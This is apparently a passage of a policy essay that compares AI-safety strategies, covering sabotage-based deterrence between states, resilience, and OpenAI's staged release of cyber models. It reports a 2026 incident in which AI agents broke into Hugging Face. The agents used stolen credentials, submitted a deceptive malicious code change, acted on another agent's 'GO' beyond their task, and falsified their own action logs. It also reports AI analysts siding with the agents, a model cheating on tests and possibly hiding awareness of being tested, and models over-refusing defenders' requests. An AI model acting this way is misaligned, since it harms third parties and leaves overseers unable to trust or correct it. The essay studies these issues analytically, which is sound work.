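Warnings went out fairly quickly. Hugging Face told the public within days of detecting the break-in, reported it to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible, the day after it discovered its connection to the break-in. It had also told the software's maker about the server flaw it discovered in early July, so that other customers could get a fix.

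An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, but the government didn't learn of it until 10 September. For those 84 days, officials couldn't check their records for harm or block the agent's way in, because they didn't know about the breach. A better monitor at the portal might have helped, as might a prompt message from anyone who already knew.

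Amodei asks companies to publish the problems they find, but a company that investigates itself may leave out the worst parts. OpenAI invited outside investigators and gave them more data when they asked. It also set the scope of their work, which excluded its safeguards and its response, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, has. That seems a fair standard for incidents that injure a third party, since the victim has no say in what the developer agrees to show.

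### Whether defenders share the attackers' faults

An AI that guards against another AI may share its blind spots if the two were trained in similar ways. The guard may excuse behavior it would engage in itself, or even help the agent it is supposed to report. A second guard of the same kind adds less protection the more its mistakes overlap with the first one's.

Wijk and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave most of the reading to AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, puts the model's share of the activity at roughly 5 percent.

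The AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change. The analysts also made more ordinary mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

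The investigators never caught an analyst lying, but they say they might have missed it. They also worry that reading the transcripts could have made the analysts more inclined to side with the agents. Events in July give that concern some basis. One agent held back from running unauthorized code at Hugging Face because it recognized that this was outside its task, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A Defender AI has to read what attackers write, so anyone who relies on one has reason to worry about how easily it can be persuaded.

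This supports a modest form of the objection. Shared training might explain the charitable summaries, but so might ordinary carelessness, and nobody gave the same transcripts to another company's model for comparison. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say that people alone could not have done such an investigation in the time available, so the alternative to using an unreliable AI analyst was to do hardly any analysis.

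A model that misbehaves in one setting might still make a decent guard in another, because a model's behavior evidently depends a great deal on its setting as well as its training. In July, some copies of the same model refused to join the attack, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. OpenAI also reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

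Using a model from another developer, as Hugging Face did, should reduce shared faults but won't eliminate them, since developers train on much of the same text and borrow each other's methods. Hugging Face gives no error rate for its AI analysts. The more dependable precaution is to keep some defenses that don't rely on an AI's judgment, such as blocked network connections, logins that expire, and records that agents can't alter. In July, agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries that investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

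Narayanan and Kapoor say deception is an engineering problem, but that depends partly on whether developers can see it. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that its score depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, published by Transformer, reports that METR was somewhat reassured because the misbehavior was fairly open and OpenAI had detected and reported it. Engineers can work on a fault like that. But Transformer also reports that another tester, Apollo Research, found that the model said far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was being tested. The model may notice tests less often, but if it notices them and leaves this out of its written reasoning, the monitors that OpenAI is counting on would miss it.

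Such a fault would do the most damage in Aschenbrenner's plan. An AI doing safety research with a hidden fault would be helping to train its successors, and the people checking its work would increasingly have to rely on other AI systems to understand it. In Buterin's plan, citizens can turn off an unreliable assistant, and Hugging Face could check its analysts' timeline against its own records.

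## Holding off rival states and disabling their AI projects

A developer can shut down its own misbehaving agents because it owns the computers they run on, but a government doesn't control the datacenters that train a rival country's AI or the army that might use it. Only two of the four families of plans address this problem. In national-lead strategies, AI makes one side so strong that rivals can neither attack it nor catch up. In the deterrence plan, states threaten to disable any AI project that might make a rival that strong.

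Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their original essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. Buterin distrusts militaries, and giving one a decisive advantage would be close to the opposite of d/acc. A government that adopted either plan would still need a separate policy toward rival armies.

### What a lead is supposed to buy

Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for a lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to act as billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could fit decades of military research into a few years. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while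 Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thinks a few months might be enough if AI research speeds itself up fast enough.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison is a weak guide to a war with China or Russia. Aschenbrenner therefore also claims that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear arsenal. In his scenario, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage the missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

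This is the most doubtful step in his argument. Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expect in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear states could harden their forces enough to keep the ability to strike back. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attack on the whole arsenal might still leave dozens of usable warheads. If a rival has 600 warheads and the attacker disables 95 percent of them, the remaining 30 could destroy 30 cities. The leader would need near-perfect success and would have to be confident of it without having tried such an attack before.

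Aschenbrenner thinks the developers of superintelligence might need to pause for six months to make sure they can control it. An alliance with a two-year lead could do that and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, it would end the pause four months behind, so he expects it would keep racing instead. He considers a safety treaty fanciful, at least in the early phase, because either side could break it and reach superintelligence first.

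Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies, which he calls an "entente," offer other countries a bargain similar to the nuclear one of the Cold War. In that bargain, the United States helped other countries use nuclear technology peacefully, they accepted limits on weapons, and American military power backed the arrangement. The coalition needs a clear advantage, which may be temporary, but he doesn't specify how long it must last. The coalition keeps adding members until its remaining adversaries would be better off accepting its terms than continuing to compete.

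Those adversaries would have to believe that the winner will keep its promises once nobody can enforce them. Delaney suggests that the United States could build the promise into its AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Defender AI would then be protecting other countries from its own government. But Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit, and China would need some way to verify that the AI had the rule.

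The lead may also not last. *Situational Awareness* describes a clear path for China to catch up. By its account, China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, could make chips good enough for large training runs, and could steal any research that American labs failed to protect. In the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Dubach adds that governments have loosened export controls and approved commercial deals where Aschenbrenner expected tighter security. An alliance strategy relies most on the political forecasts, which have been the least accurate.

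### How deterrence by sabotage would work

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to attack before any state gains sole control of superintelligence. Under their plan, MAIM, each state first spies on the other's chips, datacenters and scientists for signs of a project that could give its rival that control. A state that finds such signs raises its concerns with the rival, and if talking fails, it begins to interfere with the project.

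The interference is meant to grow in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder:

1. covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run so that the model comes out worse;
2. open cyberattacks on datacenters;
3. physical strikes on datacenters;
4. wider hostilities, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting with a milder method gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that method works before trying a more dangerous one. Delaney's own list goes further and includes assassinating researchers, using tactical nuclear weapons, and exploding a nuclear warhead high above the rival country to burn out its electronics.

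Hendrycks and colleagues propose building large datacenters far from cities. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer people, so a threat to strike would be easier to believe and an actual strike would be less likely to start a general war. They also want each state to be able to tell dangerous projects from datacenters that only run chatbots, so that no state attacks the latter.

AI is mostly the target in this plan, but it has one protective job, helping to inspect datacenters. An AI inspector could in principle read a rival's code and records, report whether the project broke an agreement, and keep everything else secret, whereas a human inspector couldn't forget what they had read. However, both governments would have to trust the inspector, including the one that didn't build it, and an inspector trained like the systems it examines might share their faults. Hendrycks and Khoja, whose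 defense of the plan appears below, call the research on such checks early but promising.

### The trigger

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion," meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, such as a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by itself. The term does not cover scientists who use AI to write code faster.

The distinction matters because a small gap in time can become a large gap in ability. At the tenfold speed in their example, a rival three months behind would be 30 months behind in research, and the gap would grow as long as the recursion continued. A six-month lag that is tolerable at ordinary speed may therefore be intolerable during a recursion. This is the best answer to Wildeford and Delaney, who note that China was only about six months behind in 2025 and doubt that anyone will get a commanding lead.

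In practice the line is blurry. Suppose AI does 60 percent of a lab's research this year, 80 percent next year and 95 percent the year after, while a few people still approve each large experiment. The lab could truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous, even if the approvals had become a formality. Critics call this gradual increase salami slicing, because each step is too small to justify an attack.

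In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, reply to this and several other criticisms. They argue that deterrence has never needed exact lines. American generals have hinted that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Courts also enforce rules that use vague words such as "reasonable." Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold like "AGI" (AI that matches people at most mental work) would mean too little to deter anyone, and they expect continuing talks to make the line clearer.

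Courts can apply a word like "reasonable" because a judge decides what it means and both parties must accept the ruling. The US and Chinese governments would each interpret the line for themselves, quite possibly during a crisis. Vagueness may still deter a cautious government from going near the line, but it makes a less cautious one more likely to cross it without realizing.

### Labs that superpowers can still break into

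In this plan, nonproliferation requires AI companies to keep their model weights away from terrorists, but deterrence requires the leading powers to be able to spy on and sabotage one another's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want labs secure enough to stop terrorists but not superpowers. Delaney lists the corresponding advice for anyone who prefers this standoff to an American race, which is not to aim for "cybersecurity level 5," the standard meant to withstand the most capable states.

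Aschenbrenner wants nearly the opposite, because the US lead his plan relies on disappears if China can copy the research. The two plans can't share a security policy, although both describe the United States and China competing over superintelligence.

Theft does less damage under MAIM than it would in his plan. One defender of MAIM, in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, points out that stealing a rival's weights is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. The theft may calm the state that was behind, but it also leaves a second copy of a dangerous model in a country that may guard it less carefully, and terrorists could steal that copy. It is also unclear whether a lab can calibrate its defenses that finely, because a flaw left open for Chinese intelligence is open to anyone who finds it, and AI is making such flaws much easier to find.

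### Whether the threats would make war more likely

In an early critique published in 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a policy research organization, called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive and warned that a state acting on poor intelligence might attack too soon. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their fear of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

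Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics misidentify the aggressor. They argue that a state seeking total dominance is coercing others, and that a state threatening its project is defending itself. This argument does not settle whether such a threat would be legal. They also argue that the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Their escalation ladder, talks and inspections are meant to reduce that danger.

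The second argument is the better one. Frightened states may well consider sabotage whatever anyone publishes, and agreeing beforehand on what the early steps mean would help. But it doesn't follow that openly organizing around preemptive attack is safer than promising not to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while both of the states that MAIM mainly concerns have them.

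Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could decide an attack on an American datacenter was too risky, because the US government declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this hint of nuclear retaliation as proof that ambiguous threats work. If it does work, it would also deter the sabotage their plan relies on. Covert and limited attacks might stay below the threshold for nuclear retaliation, but they are also the least likely to stop a determined project.

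Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states would know whom to blame for an attack. Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who fired, and AI could help an attacker imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because it works by disabling the project rather than by punishing anyone afterwards. If companies expect their training runs to fail, it hardly matters who causes the failures.

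That is true of the damage, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to serve as a warning that the other side has crossed a line, which works only if the target knows who attacked it. An American lab whose training run fails might blame China, Russia, a criminal group or its own engineers, and only one of those explanations would give Washington a reason to slow down. Hugging Face needed several days and OpenAI's help to learn whose agents had attacked it. China could claim responsibility in private, but it would then lose its deniability.

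### Whether a state would know when to act

Jason Ross Arnold makes the most detailed case that rival AI projects are hard to monitor, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). (The Center for AI Safety funds AI Frontiers, and Hendrycks edits it.) A government that watches chips and datacenters may miss a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost far less than its American competitors. Research is also spread across many labs, which makes it harder to track. Spying on a project to judge how dangerous it is looks exactly like spying to steal the technology, so monitoring may itself raise tensions.

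A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and attack. It might also fail to notice a real bid. If it believes that missing a real bid would mean permanent subjugation, it will accept many false alarms to avoid one such failure. The rival knows this and may strike first to avoid being attacked over a false alarm.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they say it is a problem in superintelligence races generally. They expect recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to detect it, and they count on inspections to improve visibility. They also reject Wildeford and Delaney's doubt that governments will recognize the stakes in time. They argue that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at risk, and that Chinese analysts are presumably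 as alert as American ones.

They are probably right that agencies will try, but it is less certain that the agencies will understand what they find. OpenAI's staff misjudged the early alerts about their own agents, even with the logs, the code and the test's designers at hand. A foreign intelligence agency working from stolen fragments would find it much harder to work out what a lab's agents were doing, and a mistake could start a war.

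### Whether sabotage would be enough

David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that a recursion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, might run too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Even if it takes months, he writes, a state that waits until thousands of automated researchers are at work has almost no margin for error.

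He also expects sabotage to delay projects without stopping them. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet worm, a cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the policy exercises Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both sides continue more slowly. The exercises have few players, but they show how a standoff might turn into ongoing sabotage.

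The threat of a delay may not deter a government that thinks it is competing for control of the world. The RAND critics argue that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is destroyed, so it might as well risk continuing. Abecassis concludes that an effective threat would have to include targets outside AI, which carries a much greater risk of a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even when it doesn't stop a project. A racing state would have to spend money and effort protecting its datacenters, which leaves less for research. It might choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. And a state that kept hardening its project while refusing to talk would reveal its intentions. They also stress that projects are exposed at present, since the largest datacenters cost billions of dollars and are hard to bury because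 they give off so much heat, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

They could have gone further, because a rival can draw level just by delaying the leader for as long as its lead. A four-month delay would erase a four-month lead if the saboteur kept working on its own AI and nobody sabotaged it in return. Abecassis's exercises suggest that somebody would. If both sides lose four months, the lead stays the same, but the world has four more months to prepare.

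He raises another difficulty that the reply doesn't resolve. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, but a state needs those inspections to see the activity it would threaten to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that inspections would allow states to set earlier, safer lines, but they don't explain how a state gets the first inspection. A crude threat based on visible things such as very large datacenters might be enough to get it, but would also threaten many harmless datacenters.

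Abecassis prefers limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, which outsiders can monitor, even though these limits would delay some of AI's benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and preserve access to today's safe applications. Monitoring would be simpler under such a treaty than under MAIM, but political agreement would be far harder to reach because the leading state would have to stop racing and give up its lead.

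### Putting odds on the standoff

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives each a rough probability, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China does the sabotage.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
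| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that the standoff will slow AI by six months or more. Raising each estimate by ten points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent. These are one researcher's judgments, and multiplying them understates how much the claims depend on one another. For example, Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

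Still, the exercise is useful because it separates the prediction that MAIM will hold AI back from the recommendation to preserve it. People who accept the 25 percent estimate could still think the attempt worthwhile if they believed that an uninterrupted race would probably end with nobody in control, or they could want governments to reject the idea if they worried more about nuclear war. The estimate also covers only the chance of a slowdown, not whether the standoff would then last for years, which Delaney thinks depends on good verification.

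### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about how superintelligence will arrive. He expects many small steps, with AI far ahead in some fields and behind in others, so no country suddenly gains the power to dominate the rest. He thinks the more likely danger is a growing series of separate incidents, some caused by malicious people and some by AI that escapes control. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened after he wrote, fits that description well. But one such incident doesn't rule out a sudden leap, and the case for MAIM depends only on there being a substantial chance of one.

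Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, each would also gather intelligence, keep up in AI development, and make its society and datacenters hard to disable. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War because it depends on a first strike being able to succeed, whereas nuclear peace rested on each side knowing that a first strike could not prevent retaliation.

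Two of his RAND colleagues, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), develop a similar idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would deter conflict by making the American AI industry resilient enough to keep operating through an attack. Another RAND paper argues that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they are better at withstanding and recovering from the damage AI causes. If that is right, Aschenbrenner's lead matters less than it appears to, and losing it is less reason to panic. Using resilience for deterrence is also closer to the approach of Kapoor and Narayanan, who rely on resilience for most other threats.

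Resilience also creates dangers between rivals. A bunker that protects a datacenter from an unjustified attack also protects a reckless project from a justified one, and a worried rival might strike before the bunker is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that an opaque, heavily hardened race would produce panic. Mazarr's promise of restraint is meant to prevent this, but a state that reached superintelligence first could break it, just as a victorious alliance could break its promises.

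Deterrence by sabotage calls for a few large datacenters in remote places, visible to rivals and only moderately protected. Mazarr would instead have the United States hide, disperse and harden its datacenters. Governments can't wait until superintelligence is close to choose between these approaches, because companies are already building the datacenters.

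## Who runs the defenses, and how early they get the best models

A superpower can pay for spies and fortified datacenters. Most of the other defenses would be the job of people with far less money, such as a hospital's two-person IT department or the volunteers who maintain an open-source program. The plans disagree about who should do this work and who should pay for it.

| Plan | Who runs the defenses | Who mostly pays | Who is likely to miss out |
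|---|---|---|---|
| d/acc | Individuals and communities, using open tools on their own devices | Users, donors and public-goods funds | People without the time, money or skill to run the tools |
| Normal-technology view | The owners of each system, with help from many agencies and regulators | Owners and taxpayers | Poor institutions, especially where government does little |
| National lead | A few AI companies and government agencies | Taxpayers and investors | Countries outside the alliance, and small organizations at home |
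| Deterrence | State security services, plus vetted customers of AI companies | Taxpayers, and customers who bear the cost of vetting | Weaker states, and honest people who can't pass the checks |

### The operators in each plan

In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, thousands of ordinary people own the air testers, and each AI assistant runs on its owner's device. No company can withdraw these tools, and they keep working if a government agency makes a mistake. But many people won't buy the devices or keep them up to date.

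Open tools also earn little, because anyone can copy them. Buterin notes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, are still proprietary. He wants better ways to fund public goods, which help very large groups but have no obvious business model. One is quadratic funding, which tops up donations from a shared pool and gives more to projects with many donors. In the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If the pool is large enough, a project with a hundred $1 donations receives $10,000, while a project with a single $100 donation receives $100.

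He acknowledges that critics call this a popularity contest and that obscure programs on which many others depend get nothing. The maintainers of those programs are often the ones struggling with security reports. His newer proposal, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. Each juror answers a small random sample. Anyone may submit an AI model that answers all the questions, and the final result is the weighted mix of models that best fits the jurors' answers. AI could be useful here because it might direct money to little-known maintainers, but deep funding only divides existing money and doesn't raise more.

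In the more advanced version of Buterin's emergency brake for d/acc, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could quietly exempt an army's chips. However, any one of the three bodies could halt the world's large-scale AI by refusing to sign, which is a lot of power to create in a plan that distrusts central authorities.

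Kapoor and Narayanan would leave the defense of each system to its owner. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask government to support owners with money and prompt warnings. They count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, though they see why people find it morally satisfying to burden the companies that create the risks.

If a new model forces thousands of hospitals to hire security staff and its developer pays none of the cost, the developer has less reason to delay the release until the hospitals are ready. Narayanan and Kapoor have suggested taxing AI companies to support journalism, and a similar tax could help pay for hospital security.

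National-lead strategies would give the strongest models to a few companies and agencies, which would decide what to share with everyone else. OpenAI isn't carrying out such a strategy, but its dealings with allied governments suggest how that sharing might work. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models. Ukraine's digital ministry uses them to protect civilian infrastructure.

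Poland's cyber emergency team, CERT Polska, used the models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers, and the manufacturer released fixes. These protect any router whose owner installs them, in any country. Defenders without the best models can therefore still benefit from them, at least for widely used products. But nobody outside a water company is likely to examine its custom control program or notice that the company has connected a pump to the internet by mistake.

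In the deterrence plan, intelligence agencies do the spying and sabotage, while AI companies vet their customers to keep out terrorists. Under what banks call know-your-customer rules, the companies confirm who each customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense. A well-intentioned independent researcher may fail these checks for lack of an employer to vouch for them. Buterin lists this kind of vetting among the harms that badly designed liability rules could encourage, along with surveillance and the exclusion of whole regions of the world.

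### Early access through Daybreak

Some AI companies now use staged release, in which chosen defenders get a model, or its more dangerous features, before the public does. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is one example. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, is an ongoing program that defenders apply to join.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the Daybreak program's two levels as of August. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer filters, for jobs such as reviewing code, studying malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically to find flaws and build exploits. Customers at both levels must prove their identity, make legal declarations and accept monitoring. From September, OpenAI also required individual users to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password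 much less useful.

The two levels differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining exploits. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0 percent, and the specialized Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0 percent. Blue access removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses. Blue customers probably have far less trouble with routine work, since the test used the kinds of request OpenAI most wants to restrict. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

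In September 2026, OpenAI restricted access further for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. A model qualifies in either of two ways:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help;
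- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

In one expert-led test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely, but to give the most advanced hacking features only to a small group of testers at first, and then to Blue customers.

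OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organizations. Fortune also reports that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue. That gives the company a reason to favor customers who can pay, and outsiders can't check whether it chose the testers by need. The same problem would arise under any plan that lets AI companies decide who counts as a trusted defender.

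Two months later, a limited number of Red customers received a stronger model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduced a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the limits that researchers set. The model built the 948 Linux exploits. OpenAI considers it better than Astra at most hacking tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber, без участия человека находящую уязвимости* reports that OpenAI expected to extend access to all Red customers within weeks.

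The Vanguard USA also reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They have a point, since a weaker model that never refuses may be more useful than a stronger one that turns down 98 of every 100 advanced requests. But Daybreak has thousands of users, and if OpenAI loosened Blue's limits, each account would become more valuable to a thief or to someone who lied on the application.

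Vetting customers also doesn't stop an agent from breaking the rules on its own, as OpenAI's did in July. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber in a simulation of that incident, the model overstepped its limits in less than 1 percent of cases, compared with about 5 percent for its predecessor, according to The Insider. OpenAI still worries that a model may recognize a test and behave better during it. A model that overstepped once in a thousand runs would still do so about 100 times if customers ran it 100,000 times.

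### The price of early access

GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and $100 per million it writes, according to C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas*. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens of OpenAI's models in a month. That many tokens would cost at least $6 million at GPT-6 Cyber's prices, and a small utility couldn't afford even a fraction of that. NATO has probably paid much less, because it was using other models.

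In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical help, which it wants defenders to use within six months. It gave priority to American organizations, including water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, and planned to add partner countries later. If 20,000 organizations shared the help equally, each would get $50,000 worth. That could pay for a lot of scanning, but because it isn't cash, a utility can't use it to hire someone to install the fixes.

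Daybreak's newer tools also depend on the customer having such a person. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes one called Defense Factory, in which agents investigate flaws and prepare patches, but engineers review and test each patch before adding it to the software. A pilot project with MS-ISAC, which helps American state and local governments defend their computers, may suit small utilities better. It combines access to the models with guided training and hands-on help organizing repairs.

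Small organizations can also get the models indirectly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a program that lets security companies build the models into products their customers already use. This suits an organization that could not run an AI agent safely by itself, but its protection then depends on OpenAI accepting its security supplier into the program. OpenAI does not guarantee interested companies a place in the program or access to a model.

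### The adaptation buffer

Staged release is only useful if defenders can get something done before attackers have a similar model. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She describes it as the period when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI but those actors can't do it yet.

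Toner's argument depends on distinguishing two targets for policy. One is the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any given time. Training them takes enormous computing clusters, which a government has some hope of tracking. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a beginner attack the power grid. The first model with that capability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of making another falls quickly.

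She asks readers to imagine that nuclear bombs needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks permanent nonproliferation for AI would become more intrusive and less effective in the same way.

Toner attributes this permanent version to Hendrycks and colleagues, but they rejected it in their revised paper. She also supports some delay, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about how much restriction is justified to get one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments and companies to work on adaptation as well as on controlling what AI can do, and Toner's buffer sets a deadline for that work.

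Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can postpone its end by keeping a new capability private for a while, and researchers can move its start earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner. For example, companies run trials to see whether their models help people make biological weapons. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already started for models that help beginners make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

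The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit for beginners, so her forecast may have been early. Acting on an early forecast does little harm if it leads to better screening of DNA orders, which is worth having anyway, but it would do more harm if a government banned a useful model.

Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will work. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or infrastructure might take too long to fix. Someone might also discover a technique that makes already publicly available models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. She doesn't apply the idea to AI that escapes human control, because societies have little experience adapting to machines more capable than people.

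### How long the buffer lasts

Two measurements from 2026 suggest that the buffer is short, consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's "at most a few months." In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on hacking tasks.

Toner mentions a longer gap, often a couple of years, between when a task needs a world-class computing cluster and when it runs on a powerful home computer. That gap matters less for most attacks, because a criminal group can rent servers to run an open-weight model too large for a laptop.

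The buffer can also shrink when a leading developer pauses training to improve safety. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in late September and resumed in October, according to The Insider. The makers of open-weight models were free to continue. A pause may still be the right decision, but it may not give defenders extra time before attackers catch up.

People who can use only open-weight models get no head start, because attackers can download the same model on the same day. This complicates d/acc, in which Buterin favors tools that people run themselves. Citizens in his plan would have to rely on other advantages, such as software with fewer flaws, or on fixes from organizations that had earlier access to a closed model.

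### What a head start is worth

A simple calculation shows how much protection a few months can give. Suppose a fix already exists on the day defenders get a new model, and attackers get an equally good model *h* months later. Suppose also that every machine without the fix has the same chance of receiving it in any given month, with an average wait of *τ* months. The number of unpatched machines then falls fast at first and more slowly later. When the attackers catch up, the share still unpatched is

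exp(−*h*/*τ*),

where exp is the exponential function.

| Average installation time (*τ*) | Unpatched after 4 months | Unpatched after 7 months | Unpatched after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
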